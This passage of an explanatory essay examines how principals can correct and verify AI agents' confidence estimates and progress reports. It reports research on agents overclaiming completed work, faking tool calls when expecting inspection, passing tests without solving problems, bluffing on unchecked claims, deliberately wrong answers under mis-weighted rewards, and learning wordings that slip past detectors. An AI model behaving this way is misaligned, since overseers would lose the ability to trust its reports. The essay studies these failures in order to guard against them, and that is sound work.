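Kaddour and colleagues' figures show that a correction based on one model can be badly wrong for another. GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished fixes an average 73% chance of being right, but only 35% were. A principal who then subtracted 38 points from other models' estimates would lower Claude Opus 4.5's average from 61% to 23%, close to its true rate of 27%. But the same correction would lower Gemini 3 Pro's average from 77% to only 39%, when its true rate was 22%.

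Models from the same developer can need different corrections. In the self-rating studies described earlier, Opus 4.8 overrated its work by about 20 points, while Opus 5 usually underrated its own by more than 10. Subtracting 20 points from Opus 5's ratings would leave them about 30 points too low. Dividing time forecasts by three works for GPT-5.6 Sol but would reduce GPT-6 Astra's forecasts to less than half the true time.

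These are rough calculations from averages in experiments designed for other purposes. A proper test would fit a correction to one version of an agent and measure how well it works on the next, using the same tasks. Until someone does that for a given agent, it seems safest to treat a new model as a new subordinate.

A correction can also become useless when the kind of work changes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small predictors of a model's confidence on 25 to 500 examples. The predictors worked well on other question sets in the same field, but much worse when moved between fields, such as from factual recall to mathematics. The agents trained to forecast their budgets also lost most of their reward on unfamiliar work. A principal should therefore keep separate records for different kinds of work, such as fixing software and searching documents.

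### Other agents as a reference class

A principal with no record for a new agent can borrow one from other agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and predicts

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*m* + *s* − *d*)),

where *d* is the task's difficulty, *m* is the ability of the language model, and *s* is the ability of its *scaffold*, the tools and instructions that turn the model into an agent. If *m* + *s* is 1, the agent has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A scaffold that is better by 0.5 raises these to 82% and 38%.

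To predict the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried, Ge and colleagues had a language model grade it on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. They fitted a formula that estimated difficulty from these grades, then tested it on tasks held back from four sets of programming problems. The table gives discrimination scores (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Set of tasks | Agent's average success rate only | Plus grades from the problem description | Plus grades from the code, tests and solution | Difficulty known from results |
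|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Someone delegating a real job has the description and usually the code, but not the solution, so their results would probably fall between the third and fourth columns. The scores also pool the results of many agents, so they partly reflect telling strong agents from weak ones. This is why the second column is well above 0.5 even though it uses no information about the tasks. Choosing between jobs for a single agent could be harder than the scores suggest. The scores also can't be compared directly with the 0.53 to 0.64 for agents' own forecasts before starting work, because each of those covered one model.

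Predictions were much better for tasks that other agents had already tried. For new combinations of a familiar model and a familiar scaffold, the method scored 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for using only the share of other agents that had solved each task. So difficulty seems to carry over fairly well from one agent to another, even though the errors in their self-assessments don't. On sets of tasks that no agent had tried, the scores fell to 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO.

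The method can't predict how a completely new model will do, but a short test can supply the missing information. Ge and colleagues simulated a test that always picks the task on which the agent's chances look closest to even, because its result will be the most informative. Their starting estimate of the agent's ability, which combined the abilities of the model and the scaffold, was off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn an even chance into a forecast of 69% or 31%. An evaluator who started with almost no information and picked tasks at random needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy. As with shrinkage, the starting point mattered less as results came in, and after about 40 tasks it hardly mattered.

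Ge and colleagues mainly report discrimination, so a principal would still need to check the calibration of these forecasts.

### Counting finished work

Counting finished work is reliable only if unfinished items can't be counted as finished. For software, the count usually comes from tests, which a program can run without asking the agent anything.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls test results the most widely trusted reward for training agents to fix software, but describes how they can mislead. A faulty fix can pass because the tests don't cover the fault, and a good one can fail. An agent can also pass without solving the problem, for example by finding the official fix on the internet. Ge and colleagues cite research that found that flaws in widely used sets of tasks could misstate agents' performance by up to 100%.

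Agents can also keep trying for longer than most contractors would. Suppose an agent can't solve a problem, but each faulty attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 65%. If one passes, the principal will count the job as finished, although the problem is still unsolved. Keeping some tests hidden and running them once at the end would help, for the same reason that unannounced visits to a building site do.

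The same weakness affects simpler counts. In the file-review experiments, a program counted a file as read if the agent had seen one line of it. That was good enough for studying agents that weren't trying to satisfy the count. But if a user announced that only files counted this way would earn credit, an agent could get full credit by printing the first line of every file.

### Reviewing the transcript

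An observer is most useful when their mistakes differ from the subordinate's. AI agents are in one respect easier to observe than any army, because a transcript can include every command and its result. The program that runs the agent has to store the transcript where the agent can't change it, since some agents have faked tool calls when they expected an inspection. But few people have time to read a long transcript, so the reader is often another model.

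A detector of this kind caught most false claims in reports from real projects. Judging whether the work itself is good seems harder. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' main experiments were copies of the agents, and a copy might share the agent's blind spots or favour its own work. When the researchers swapped models, GPT rated its own fixes' chance of success 23 points higher than that of another model's fixes. Some of this gap may have been deserved, because GPT's fixes succeeded more often, and Gemini also rated GPT's fixes 19 points above its own. Reviewers were overconfident in every combination of reviewer and author, so using a reviewer from a different developer doesn't solve the problem.

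Asking several models doesn't necessarily help either. Before work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs in the finished fixes, the models agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Out of 100 tasks, that is about 17 correct agreements instead of 11, and 27 wrong ones instead of 76. A principal who treated the models' agreement as independent confirmation would still be wrong in most of the cases where they agreed.

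There seems to be little to lose by having a different model judge an agent's work. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested how well five models, without special training, could predict whether five models' answers were correct. Models had no consistent advantage in judging their own answers, so they apparently lacked the inside knowledge that people often have of their own work.

A person can still read a few random transcripts and use the results to correct the other progress reports. This works the same way as it does for crews laying cable, and it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

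### Training for calibrated confidence

Agents don't have salaries, but a developer who knows the right answers can use a scoring rule to train them. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer gives a model's responses a numerical reward, which can include the score from this rule, and adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely. Most users can't retrain the agents they use, so this method is mainly for developers.

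Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer a question and state its confidence *q*. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The second part is the Brier score. If a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating *q* = *p*, which makes the expected reward *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

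The study used 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from many of them so that the model often lacked the information it needed.

| | Correct answers | Calibration error | Discrimination score | Calibration error in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
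| Same model, with a separate program stating its confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correct answers and calibrated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers seems to have given confidence ratings near 100% every time, since its calibration error of 0.37 is exactly the share of questions it got wrong. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Unlike rescaling, it also improved discrimination. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

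The third row may matter more to users, because training the separate program takes only a record of the model's answers and which were right. Someone who can't retrain an agent could train such a program on the agent's past jobs, although they would have to repeat the training for each new model.

If the reward puts too much weight on the Brier score relative to correctness, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the developer doubles the weight on the Brier score. A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly would then expect 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 for an honest attempt, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The same is true of every question where the model has less than an even chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that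 models do exploit badly designed rewards for confidence and lose accuracy mainly on harder questions, which is consistent with this example.

Later work has extended the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning. But in these experiments the model earns rewards for judging single answers. The nearest test on longer jobs is the one in which a small model learned to forecast its budget, and its forecast ranges still missed the actual figure more than half the time on the puzzles it had trained on.

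### Training for truthful accounts of work

Rewards can also teach agents to overstate what they have done. Suppose an agent has read 80 of 100 files, and a grader sees only its final report. The agent will probably score higher if it claims to have read them all than if it admits that it left 20 unread, so training will make the false claim more likely. Smyth and colleagues add that a longer job takes more effort to finish but no more effort to claim as finished. The temptation to overstate is therefore greatest on long, tedious jobs.

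The argument depends on graders making mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with a football referee who is rewarded for every decision that an infallible video review finds correct. He does best by always saying what he believes is most likely. If the reviewers are sometimes wrong, he may do better by saying what they will believe.

Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the results tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to those results, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate. But persuasive wording alone doesn't fool every judge. In a test they cite, fixed, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

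#### A controlled test of bluffing

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested the argument more directly. In one set-up, small models judged whether a short Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed, and a program checked that input. The reward was *r* for a valid input and *b* for answering "correct", which nothing checked.

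On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* only if the model finds a valid input, which it does with probability *p*. Honesty therefore pays better on average when

*p* × *r* > *b*.

One of the models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

Bottman and Oblomkov tried this in seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No model that earned more than the break-even reward for honesty ended up mostly bluffing. In six of the seven, models ended up bluffing when the reward was low enough, and then gave the honest answer at most 3% of the time. In both set-ups with code, a reward 5% below break-even was low enough.

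Checking also did more than change the average reward. In the logic puzzles, a model judged whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. It earned *b* for claiming that the statement followed, even without a valid proof. To earn *r* for answering that it didn't, the model had to list everything that did follow, and a program checked the list. In each of nine comparisons below the break-even level, one model earned *r* only for valid lists, while another earned it at random, initially at the same average rate. Five of the nine checked models ended up mostly honest, although four of them first fell to between 6% and 48% honest answers. All nine randomly rewarded models collapsed into bluffing. Checking rewarded models for getting better at compiling the lists, and some improved fast enough that honesty earned more than bluffing.

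Rewarding reports of failure too heavily caused the opposite problem. When the reward was three times the break-even level, one code model classified only 45% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% before training, and another classified only 52% as correct, down from 74%. Developers who set this reward too high may therefore get agents that report failures that never happened.

The models that bluffed on the logic puzzles could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple formula that read the true answer from a model's internal activity. After training, the formula still ranked the two kinds of puzzle almost perfectly (0.92 to 0.99), but its old cut-off misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles on which the models bluffed. A developer might be able to use such a formula to check a report, but would have to recalibrate it after each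 round of training.

These experiments show that rewarding unchecked claims can cause bluffing. But they used small models that gave one short answer at a time, so they can't show how much of the overclaiming by today's agents comes from such rewards.

#### Rewarding admissions in large models

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks, rewarded it for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the false claims. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete, compared with 73% for the Claude models.

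The training may still have helped, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-5.6 would have behaved without it. But the result suggests that an agent that admits when a task is impossible may still not admit that it stopped early on a task it could have finished. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough while the rest of training still favours the appearance of success. They want developers to compare final reports with the full record of the work. A developer could test how much this would help by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, with graders who see the transcript for one copy and only the report for the other, and then counting each copy's overclaims.

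### Will agents learn to get round the correction?

A contractor who learns that a principal adds half to every estimate may start to understate estimates further. An agent's model doesn't change while it is in use, so it can't learn from past corrections unless they appear in its instructions or saved notes. A principal who corrects the agent's figures afterwards, without telling it, should therefore avoid a cycle in which each side adjusts for the other's adjustments. But an agent can still react to a check it expects, as the agents that faked tool calls did, and a developer may train the next version on how users responded to the last one.

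Using a detector in training is riskier than using it to inspect finished reports. Suppose a false claim of completion earns the full reward if the detector misses it and nothing if the detector catches it. The detector described earlier missed about 13% of false claims, so at first the agent does better by admitting failure as long as an admission earns more than about 13% of the full reward. But training rewards the false claims that the detector misses. If the agent learns a wording that the detector misses half the time, an admission has to earn more than half the full reward. The 13% figure wouldn't reflect this change, because it comes from ordinary sessions with agents that had presumably never trained against the detector.

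This is still a prediction, but Bottman and Oblomkov's results make it plausible. A developer could guard against it by keeping a second detector out of training and having people check a random sample of reports from each new version.

| Method | What it assumes | Evidence for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting from past records | The agent keeps reporting in the same way | Errors differ widely between models and versions, so a correction may not survive an update |
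| Using other agents as a reference class | Tasks that are hard for other agents are hard for this one | Works well on tasks other agents have tried, less well on new kinds of task |
| Counting finished work | An item can't pass without being done | Programs can do the counting, but agents can pass tests without solving the problem |
| Reviewing transcripts | The reviewer's mistakes differ from the agent's | A detector caught most false claims, but models judging the quality of work were overconfident together |
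| Rewarding calibrated confidence | The developer knows the outcomes | Works for single answers, with little evidence on long jobs |
| Rewarding truthful reports | An honest report earns more than a bluff | Shown in small models, and mostly argued for large ones |
| Discounting without telling the agent | The agent doesn't find out | Argued from how agents work |
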